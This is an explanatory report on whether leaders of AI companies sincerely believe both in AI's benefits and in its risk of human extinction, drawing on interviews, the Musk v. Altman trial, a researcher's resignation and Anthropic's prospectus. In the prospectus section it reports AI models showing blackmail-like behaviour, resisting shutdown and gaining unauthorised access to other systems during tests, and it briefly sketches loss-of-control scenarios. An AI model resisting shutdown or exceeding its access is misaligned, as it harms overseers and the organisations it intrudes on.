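# Do the people building advanced AI believe in its promise, and may they gamble with human extinction to reach it?

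## What have the builders of advanced AI said about its promise and its dangers?

A small group of companies develops the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude; Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk runs xAI. All four expect enormous benefits from AI, but they have also warned, in interviews or by signing a public statement, that it could wipe out humanity. Many of the researchers at these companies hold both views. In this report, "the builders" means these executives and researchers together.

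Builders sometimes describe both the promise and the danger in a single answer. In January 2023 Altman gave an interview to StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter. In the transcript at Smoking Robot, another newsletter, he imagined AI systems that add more to human knowledge in one year than people have in 70,000, and a world of "unbelievable abundance". He thought the good case was so good that anyone describing it would sound crazy. The bad case, he said, was "lights out for all of us". Bove (2023) put that line in the headline of *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both ...*.

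In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, and his colleague Evan Hubinger wrote a post putting the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. In response, Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, compared this to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

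### Four terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "superintelligence" in a 2014 book. He defines it, according to The Independent's *What is superintelligence?*, as an AI that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". At least one company has made it an explicit goal. In the essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) calls OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else.

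Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. In the same essay, Altman calls for more than this. He wants a robust guarantee that AI systems will act towards what people collectively want over the long term. He cites social media feeds as an everyday failure, because their algorithms are very good at keeping people scrolling in the moment, often at the expense of what they want in the long run.

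An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Several of the builders' warnings concern a loss of control that some people might survive, which would still be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent. Axios reported that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that superintelligence without more robust alignment would probably mean a permanent loss of control, and that "most people could die".

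The last term, p(doom), uses the notation of probability theory for a person's stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe. It has no fixed meaning, because some speakers use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it for something less severe.

### The promised benefits

The most detailed account of AI's promise is Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He starts from what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It can do whatever a person can do at a computer, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. His forecasts all describe what could happen in the five to ten years after it arrives.

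Amodei does not expect an overnight transformation, because extra intelligence helps a field only until something else becomes scarce, just as more pilots don't help an air force that is short of planes. He lists the likely bottlenecks: cells and animals grow at their own pace, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits change slowly, and physics sets absolute limits. Clever work can get around some of these over time.

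Amodei is most confident about biology. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. He infers that a shortage of ingenuity limits these discoveries, because the same few researchers often make several of them, and because biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria for some 25 years before anyone realized it could edit genes. If powerful AI raised the rate of such discoveries tenfold, 50 to 100 years of progress would fit into 5 to 10. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, since experiments take a minimum time and have to follow one another.

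From this "compressed 21st century" he derives a list:

- prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease;
- cancer deaths and new cases down by 95 percent or more;
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and cures for most mental illness;
- a human lifespan of about 150 years.

He wrote that, on an aggressive timetable, all this could be in place 7 to 12 years after the essay, between 2031 and 2036. He called the list guesswork and said its details would almost certainly prove wrong. Most of the list depends on the tenfold figure, which is also a guess.

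Amodei is less sure about what AI will do for societies than about what it will do in laboratories. He thinks that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He also sketches a "dream scenario" of 20 percent annual growth in the developing world, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in 5 to 10 years. At that rate it would take about ten years, because the $2,000 a head that he gives for the region would grow to about $5,000 in five years and about $12,400 in ten. He sees no strong reason to think that AI favours peace or democracy, and he proposes that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in the technology and share the benefits with countries that support the coalition.

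*The Gentle Singularity*, which Altman published in June 2025, is shorter and looser but gives dates for its predictions. He expected systems that can "figure out novel insights" in 2026 and perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. He also expected that one person would be able to get far more done in 2030 than in 2020, and that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" during the 2030s. He speculated that by 2035 the world might solve high-energy physics one year and begin to colonise space the next. In a February 2025 post, he wrote that one could now imagine curing all diseases. The word singularity usually means a sudden break after which nobody can predict events, but Fortune (2026) noted that Altman means a more gradual change that begins while people are still in control and daily life feels normal.

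Hassabis also told CBS's *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that an end to disease might be within reach in about a decade. Musk's vision of what AI will bring is the least worked out. He has often predicted that AI and robots will make work optional. ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence and collects dated quotations about it, quotes him as forecasting in January 2026 that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. In February 2025 he put the chance of a good outcome at 80 percent.

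The conditions attached to these promises matter as much as the dates. Amodei describes a world in which "everything goes right" and leaves misaligned systems to the discussion of risks. Altman's path to abundance begins with solving the alignment problem. The world then has to make superintelligence cheap and keep any one person, company or country from controlling it. Musk seems to hope for a good outcome without human control. In February 2026 he said it would be foolish to assume people could keep control of something vastly more intelligent than they are.

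The promises and the warnings are consistent, then. Both follow from the premise that these systems will become extraordinarily capable, and the benefits depend on avoiding the dangers. Amodei says he dwells on risks because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a good future. He adds a tactical reason, that market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, while deliberate effort can change the odds of disaster. He also worried that a company praising its own technology would look like a propagandist.

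### The dangers they have named

Several of these warnings predate the companies. Musk guessed in October 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

That post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, also explains how the disaster would come about. The machine could cause it without being evil, because most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and people are using those resources. Altman compared the machine's attitude towards people with a person's attitude towards the bacteria they wash off their hands. He had learned as a student that programs often reach their targets in ways their programmers did not foresee, and he thought that self-improving software might seem to advance slowly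 and then get out of control very quickly. He wrote that surviving the development of such a machine "may not be possible".

Altman's best-known line from that year was a flippant remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Shin (2023), writing in *Fortune*, judged it "at least partially in jest", and its wording varies slightly between versions, so it deserves less weight than the blog post. In a more revealing post from December 2017, *The Merge*, Altman argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. He wrote that people could either become the "biological bootloader" (the small program that starts a larger one) for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or merge with the machines, which he thought was probably the best case.

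By the "lights out" interview in 2023, his emphasis had shifted, and he said that in the short term he worried more about accidental misuse than about an AI that wakes up and decides to be evil. *The Gentle Singularity* does not mention extinction, and the dangers it describes are lost jobs, concentrated power and small misalignments multiplied across hundreds of millions of users. But in October 2025, according to ControlAI, an interviewer asked him whether he still regarded superintelligence as the greatest threat to the existence of mankind, and he answered yes.

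Most builders share one warning, the single-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; and Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, two co-founders of xAI. The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the first signatories. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

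The organisers kept the statement short so that people with different worries could all sign it, but this left it vague. The sentence gives no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would happen, and it commits nobody to stop building anything. People who put the risk at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in three could both sign it honestly.

In January 2026, Amodei published a long sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*, this time about what could go wrong. He wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he thinks governments, technology companies and the public all vastly underestimate the danger, but he still insists that he is optimistic.

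On 23 September 2026 Amodei and Altman briefed the United Nations Security Council. Amodei told the council that, "if managed poorly", AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. The two dangers he had in mind, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, were terrorists using AI to make biological weapons and AI systems becoming too capable for their developers to control.

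Altman also named two dangers. People could "lose control of the future to AI" because it moves too fast for anyone to follow or intervene, and a small group could use it to impose its worldview on everyone else, according to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is "Risk to Humanity as a Whole"*. Zee News' *'Too powerful, too intimidating'* reports that he spoke of new medicines and better schools in the same speech. He asked for "extreme care" but rejected both "doomerism" and blind optimism, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). On the wager itself, Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying that the industry must not accept too much risk "just because the benefits are too great and important to slow down".

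Neither man used the word "extinction" in the remarks that reporters quoted from that session. Losing control of the future is an existential risk by the usual definition, but a diplomat in the room could have taken it to mean something much milder.

### What the percentages measure

Altman did not put a number on any of these warnings. Other builders have given numbers, which newspapers tend to print side by side as if they were answers to the same question.

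Amodei's risk estimates are hard to compare because each describes a different event. In July 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that things would probably go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". In October 2023 he gave 10 to 25 percent for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In September 2025 an interviewer asked for his p(doom), which Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defines as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei replied that he hated the term and gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". That phrase covers more than extinction. A war that wrecked civilisation but left survivors would surely count, and a permanent worldwide dictatorship might. The move from 10 to 25 percent therefore doesn't show that he became more alarmed.

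Musk does mean extinction. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him in March 2025 how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity, he said 20 percent, maybe 10, within five to ten years. A month earlier he had put the chance of a good outcome at 80 percent and the chance of annihilation at 20 percent, leaving no probability for bad outcomes short of annihilation.

Legg's estimate, from June 2011, is a conditional probability that assumes human-level AI has arrived. Asked about extinction-level consequences of AI, he first said that he did not know, then put the chance within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". To compare this with Musk's figure, one has to multiply it by the chance that human-level AI arrives. In January 2025 Legg put the chance of that happening within three years at 50 percent, which gives a product between 2.5 and 25 percent. The two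 inputs are fourteen years apart, so the result only illustrates the method.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, according to Axios. In June 2024, however, he said that he actually put the existential threat above 50 percent, but did not usually say so because other people thought it was lower.

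| Speaker and date | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, June 2011 | "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction within a year of human-level AI, if that arrives | ControlAI |
| Amodei, July 2023 | 10–20% | AI "will go wrong", with no further definition | Fortune |
| Amodei, October 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | ControlAI |
| Hinton, June 2024 | Over 50% | "Existential threat", before allowing for others' views | ControlAI |
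| Musk, February 2025 | 20% | Annihilation, no date | ControlAI |
| Musk, March 2025 | 10–20% | Annihilation of humanity within 5 to 10 years | ControlAI |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios |

Most of these are offhand replies to interviewers, and a campaign group preserved many of them because they are alarming. They are good evidence of what the speakers were willing to say in public, but they may not be reliable as estimates.

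### Builders who disagree

AI leaders have never all agreed with the extinction warning. When the Center for AI Safety listed the companies whose executives had signed it in 2023, it noted that leaders from Meta had not. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the most honoured researchers in the field, has been a persistent critic of the warning. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that talk of AI as a threat to humanity was nonsense. He argues that today's language models don't really understand the physical world and cannot plan, and that intelligence does not by itself create a wish to dominate. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, shares other AI leaders' ambition but not their fear of extinction. In a public letter of July 2025, he promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone and wrote a few lines on safety, about reducing risks and being careful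 about which models to release openly.

LeCun thinks the disaster will not happen. A few others think it or something close to it might happen, but are less troubled by the prospect. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), said in September 2023 that people should prepare for the succession from humanity to AI and not fear it. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, wrote in June 2025 that if humans went extinct and AI systems took over, it "would not be a total moral catastrophe".

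It is hard to tell from remarks like these how common the darker view is inside the companies. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, said in May 2023 that he had met nobody at the AI laboratories who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" below 1 percent. But the people he meets, as an investor with such worries, are unlikely to be a random sample of those who work there.

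Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, which owns Hassabis's company, falls somewhere in between. In June 2025 he called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but said he was still optimistic. He reasoned that if the probability of doom were high, all of humanity would at some point unite to lower it. That would require people outside the companies to believe the warnings in time.

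## Do they mean what they say?

Executives who predict that AI will end disease and warn that it could end humanity are making two separate claims. They may believe both, or they may be using both to sell something. They may also believe one and exaggerate the other. For example, an executive who fears the danger but needs investors might exaggerate the benefits.

An executive would probably give a warm interview about curing cancer under any of these four hypotheses, so the interview does little to separate them. Better evidence comes from situations where we would expect people to behave differently depending on which hypothesis is true: when they speak without an audience, when the law punishes a false statement, or when acting on a belief costs money. An act is a costly signal of a belief if it would be expensive for someone who did not hold that belief.

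| Hypothesis | In private | When selling shares | When safety costs money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sincere | As hopeful and as worried as in public | Warnings stay in, even if they put buyers off | Pays at least part of the cost |
| Both sales talk | Indifferent to both | Loud about both | Pays nothing it can avoid |
| Benefits sincere, danger exaggerated | Hopeful, and calmer about the danger than in public | Loud about the danger if that makes the product look powerful | Pays only to fix ordinary faults |
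| Danger sincere, benefits exaggerated | More frightened and less hopeful than in public | Loud about the benefits, quiet about the danger | Pays, and looks for a way to stop |

People don't fit neatly into these four types. Someone can half believe a thing, or come to believe it because it benefits them to. A company of several thousand employees probably contains all four.

### Fear as advertising

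The most common suspicion is that the builders exaggerate the danger because it sells. The strongest version of this marketing hypothesis has three parts. A warning that a product might end the world also implies that the product is immensely powerful, so a customer may infer that it can handle routine work such as accounting. Investors hear that this is the most important technology in history, and that the company selling it is responsible enough to worry. Frightened legislators may then pass rules on testing and licensing that a large company can afford to follow and a start-up cannot. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, critics made much the same charge against Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026, saying that the companies were raising their valuations and inviting regulation that would favour them as the dominant firms.

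The timing added to the suspicion, because Anthropic's employees made their most alarming statements while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. The State of AI, a small industry site, argued that existential risk had for five years been an "unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to discuss, and that discussing it had helped to set the company's products apart. An executive could exaggerate the danger without telling an outright lie. Someone who privately puts it at 2 percent may notice that audiences pay more attention to 20 percent, and gradually move towards the higher figure.

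Sceptics often cite the computer scientist Cal Newport, though he does not quite hold the marketing hypothesis. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argued that the real hazard is narrow and lies in programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next action and then carry it out, when developers give them hacking tools, remove the safety checks and leave them running unsupervised for days. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he wrote that nobody knows how to build superintelligence. He described the claim that AI systems will improve themselves until they reach it as a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction solemnly without engaging with the technical details.

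Newport thinks the extinction warnings are wrong but that the people giving them are sincere. He allows that OpenAI's hopes for a share sale may have pressured its researchers to do well on a hacking test, but conversations with sources connected to the companies persuaded him that commitment to futurist ideas drives most of the companies' reckless behaviour. He compares this commitment to a religion whose believers expect a digital god either to heal the world or to destroy it. Newport is hostile to the companies and has no reason to flatter them, so his view is moderate evidence that the people building AI sincerely believe in both its promise and its danger.

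One of his supporting arguments is weaker. He says that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop work on the dangerous agents with almost no effect on their projected revenue, which would make a purely commercial motive puzzling. But Anthropic told investors that its success depends in large part on developing the most capable models, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

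### Replies to the marketing hypothesis

Several of the warnings predate the products. Legg, Musk and Altman all gave theirs between 2011 and early 2015, before OpenAI existed. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades, according to the transcript at openparliament.ca. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product. But he said they are desperate, because they believe they are a few years from building something that scares them, and they want somebody to step in and defuse the race.

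The founders had also heard warnings about the danger from people with no commercial stake in AI. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says its writers spoke to Altman and Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI and told them the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. The writers also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to build ever larger models.

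The early statements are strong evidence that these men sincerely feared AI at the time. They are weaker evidence about 2026, because a fear can fade while talking about it stays useful. Altman's later record is uneven, but it does not fit the marketing story well either. According to the same page, when he addressed Congress in 2023 he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects, but left out the threat to humanity's existence he had described in 2015. If he were using talk of extinction to obtain favourable rules, he would have had good reason to raise it with lawmakers.

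Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for AI, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, which rents out computing power, have both dismissed the danger. If fear sold AI, we would expect suppliers like these to spread fear too. This is moderate evidence against the idea that talk of doom is good for business in general, but such talk could still help a young laboratory that needs attention.

Companies' requests for regulation are weak evidence of sincerity unless we know what kind of rule they want. Defenders also argue that a firm interested only in sales would hardly ask governments to restrain it, but the marketing hypothesis includes seeking rules that shut out rivals. Licences and paperwork burden newcomers most, while a limit on the pace of development most burdens the leaders, who could lose their lead. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,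 called the race towards self-improving AI risky and supported binding rules that might make every company slow down. In a 2026 policy essay, Amodei conceded that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions.

In 2024, however, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early American attempt to set binding safety rules for the largest models. Calling for limits in general is easier than supporting a bill that would bind one's own company, so the public appeals are only slight evidence that the fear is sincere.

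Finally, people outside the companies share the fear. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, guessed that year that there was a 15 percent chance of AI killing everyone. Some outsiders are less independent than others. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified about AI's dangers in the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI, and Musk's lawyers paid him $5,000 an hour, according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). But Russell had already been giving such warnings for years. Outsiders' opinions can't show what Altman or Amodei thinks, but they make it less surprising that an informed person would hold the belief, so there is less need to look for a hidden motive.

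### Musk v. Altman

That lawsuit put some of the builders' private dealings on the record. Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed the charitable purpose of the organisation he had helped found and fund. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and the jury rejected his claim in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

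Musk told the court that he had long had "extreme concerns" about AI. He also testified that "we all could die" and spoke of a "Terminator outcome", according to Geo News' *Elon Musk warns of 'apocalyptic' AI risks in OpenAI trial*. He said this under oath, but the oath adds little because prosecutors can hardly ever prove that someone lied about how worried he is. The testimony also helped his case, since turning a charity meant to keep AI safe into a business looks worse the more dangerous AI is. SFist's *In OpenAI Trial, Elon Musk Really Wants Jury to Know* (2026) raised the suspicion that he stressed the danger for this reason, and reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers eventually cut him off, saying, "They got it. It's enough."

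While the jury was out of the room, the judge pointed out that Musk, despite his talk of danger, was building his own company in the "exact same space", AP reported. That casts some doubt on whether he fears AI, but someone who fears a technology may still want to be the one who controls it.

Older evidence from the trial is more useful, because nobody produced it for a jury. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, when it was a nonprofit and could pay him no return, and he testified that he could have set it up as an ordinary company. The donation is evidence that he believed AI was important, though it was small next to his fortune. OpenAI replies that he later wanted a for-profit company under his own control. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) describes an email shown in court in which Musk wrote that OpenAI was not a "serious counterweight"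 to Google's DeepMind.

Altman testified that the other co-founders once asked Musk what would happen to the company if he controlled it and then died. Musk answered that he had not thought about it much and might pass control to his children. Altman called this a "hair-raising moment". People seldom argue over who will inherit control of a technology they regard as a sales pitch, so the exchange is fairly strong evidence that not everything was sales talk. It is weaker evidence that the founders feared extinction. By Altman's account, they worried that one person would hold too much power, and he had an obvious interest in telling it that way in 2026.

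Musk also recounted a private conversation with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page reportedly replied that this would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist". If this account is accurate, two of the most powerful people in the industry discussed extinction as a real possibility with no customers present. Musk was competing with Page's company when he testified, but the physicist Max Tegmark also describes the two men's argument in his book *Life 3.0* (2017).

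The trial also made Altman's statements about his own beliefs less credible. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a sworn deposition that he had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when she was asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Other former colleagues testified that he had resisted the board's oversight, and Altman mostly replied that he was unaware of the accusations or asked to see the specific testimony. None of this favours one hypothesis over another, because a man who misleads colleagues could be misleading the public about the benefits, the danger or both. But it is a reason to rely less on his word and more on his conduct.

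### Coxon and Hubinger

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but not fake. He thought researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they believed a competitor would otherwise move faster. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

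He also denied that talk of extinction was a marketing stunt, writing that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. He claimed that many executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press but expressed fear to him in private.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He gave his personal estimate of over 10 percent within a decade and wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to develop one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg,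 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Anthropic issued no corporate response to the resignation, according to The Next Web.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning when he did. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reported that he had been there for four months, and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He left just before one of the largest share sales in history. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He did keep shares in OpenAI, and the resignation made him famous, with his post drawing more than 115 million views. Even so, few people would give up such a holding over a danger they thought imaginary, so his departure is strong evidence that he fears what he says he fears.

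Coxon's report about executives is evidence of other people's beliefs rather than his own. If executives were exaggerating the danger for the market, they should sound calmer in private than in public, but he described them as less calm in private. This is the most direct evidence against the marketing hypothesis, though it would be stronger if he had named or quoted the executives. Four months is also a short time to get to know a company's leaders, though he had worked at OpenAI before that.

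Hubinger gave up nothing by writing his post, so his 10 percent estimate is weak evidence that he means what he says. His admission that his employer has no plan is stronger evidence, because a company that used danger to advertise would want its staff to say that AI is perilous and that only the company knows how to handle it. Hubinger is the company's head of alignment science, and he made the admission publicly, weeks before it offered its shares for sale.

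The confirmations from Hubinger, Marks and Benton add some weight, but less than three independent confirmations would, because all three work on safety at the same company and people who choose that job tend to fear AI already. Axios reporters said they had talked with a wider group, dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, over several months and found them "increasingly spooked and concerned". But those insiders knew they were talking to journalists, and Axios itself called such vague warnings impossible to validate.

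The size of Coxon's audience proves nothing either way. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew about 6 million views, while Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to timing, including a public backlash against data centres. He cites research on how repetition can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. The earlier resignations do show that Coxon was not an isolated case. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI.

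### Anthropic's prospectus

Before the share sale, several writers expected the prospectus to settle whether the people building AI mean what they say. An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission as part of a registration statement, Form S-1. They argued that people can post on X without consequence, but officers and directors sign the registration statement and large banks stand behind it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would describe the end of civilisation in the usual language of risk.

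Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October 2026. Of its 335 pages, 93 deal with risk, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company warned that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them or give them a high degree of autonomy. It said that its safety measures might not keep up with its models, and that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, though it had found no evidence that they pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

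Securities law makes all this weaker evidence than it looks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a registration statement that misstates an important fact or leaves out one they needed to avoid being misled. If they are right, the company has almost no defence, and its directors, the officers who sign and the banks that sell the shares may have to pay as well. Leaving out a risk that later comes about can cost billions, while listing one that never does costs almost nothing. Courts also tend to dismiss complaints from investors whom the prospectus specifically warned. Lawyers therefore list every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that a sprawling list is common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

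Anthropic had a further reason to mention extinction in its prospectus. Its chief executive had talked about the danger for years, and leaving it out would have exposed the company to a lawsuit. The company would probably have included the same warning even if everyone there privately thought the danger was negligible. The phrase "existential risks" is therefore very weak evidence that the company was being sincere rather than exaggerating.

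Comparing Anthropic with other companies gets around part of this problem, since the law applies to all of them. Mills counted about 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. But Meta went public in 2012, and Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker with no reputation for predicting doom, devoted 50,400 words to risk in a recent filing. SpaceX is a better comparison because it had merged with Musk's xAI and sold shares in June 2026, weeks after Musk told a jury that AI could kill everyone. Its risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages. Mills judged Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes". If she is right, Anthropic had some freedom in how far to go and used more of it than SpaceX did, which is weak evidence that the fear at Anthropic is sincere.

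*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledged concern about existential risk even "within our organization". This detail is harder to attribute to caution, because it is a claim about what the company's own people think now, and the law punishes false statements of fact as well as omissions. However, Hubinger's post had already made that concern impossible to deny.

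Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI companies' documents at length on his blog thezvi, read the filing and had the opposite complaint to the critics'. He found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice", treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He thought the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. The quoted passages support him on at least one point, since none of them includes a probability or an admission, like Hubinger's, that there is no plan. The closest is the statement, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful".

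If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, it is evidence against the marketing hypothesis, because a company that exaggerates danger to raise money should exaggerate most in the document it uses to raise money. The filing's restrained tone fits Coxon's claim that the builders sound calmer in formal settings than they feel, though lawyers would tone down almost anything. Mowshowitz takes the danger very seriously and judges the filing against his own fears, so his reading is not neutral.

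The filing is even weaker evidence of whether the company believes in the benefits. Anthropic uses the term "Company Purpose", meaning the development of AI for humanity's benefit, 42 times, and then warns that it cannot assure investors of achieving it. The same legal incentives produce that disclaimer, so it is not evidence of private doubt. The warnings did not put buyers off, though nobody can know what the shares would have fetched without them. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when its shares began trading on 19 November, and the price closed 17 percent higher on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).

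### What the spending supports

Conduct can be better evidence of belief than words, and the largest commitment in Anthropic's IPO filing is to pay for computing power. Estimates of the total vary with what they include. The Los Angeles Times put the non-cancellable deals at roughly $500 billion, while Mills put the computing commitments at $750 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. On Mowshowitz's figures, that is about 23 times Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months and six times the cash and short-term investments it held. The deals include at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, Musk's company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

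Anthropic owes most of this money whether or not it needs the computers. A company that thought its technology was mostly hype would expect such contracts to ruin it. The spending is strong evidence that Anthropic's executives expect AI to become very powerful, or at least very profitable. Investors would bear much of the loss if the executives are wrong, which weakens this evidence a little.

An executive could spend this much on AI and still think it might kill him. Suppose that AI will kill everyone with probability *p* whatever this one company does, and that the contracts will earn a profit *V* if people survive. If everyone dies, the company's bank balance no longer matters. The expected gain from signing is therefore (1 − *p*) × *V*, which is positive whenever *V* is positive and *p* is below 1. So an executive who puts *p* at 25 percent signs, just as he would if he put it at zero.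 Mowshowitz makes the same point about Anthropic's securities, remarking that its shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

The calculation is different for an executive who thinks the company's own spending raises *p* and who cares about the people who would die, because that person has a reason to avoid the contracts that isn't financial. The builders usually answer that rivals would create the danger anyway. That argument needs separate examination, but if they believe it, their spending is not evidence that they are secretly unafraid.

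The spending also doesn't show that companies believe AI will go well for everyone. *V* is the company's profit, so a firm would buy the same chips whether it expected AI to cure cancer or to enrich its shareholders while putting millions out of work. Spending half a trillion dollars or more is evidence only that companies believe the first half of the promise, that these systems will be extraordinarily capable.

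### What the pauses support

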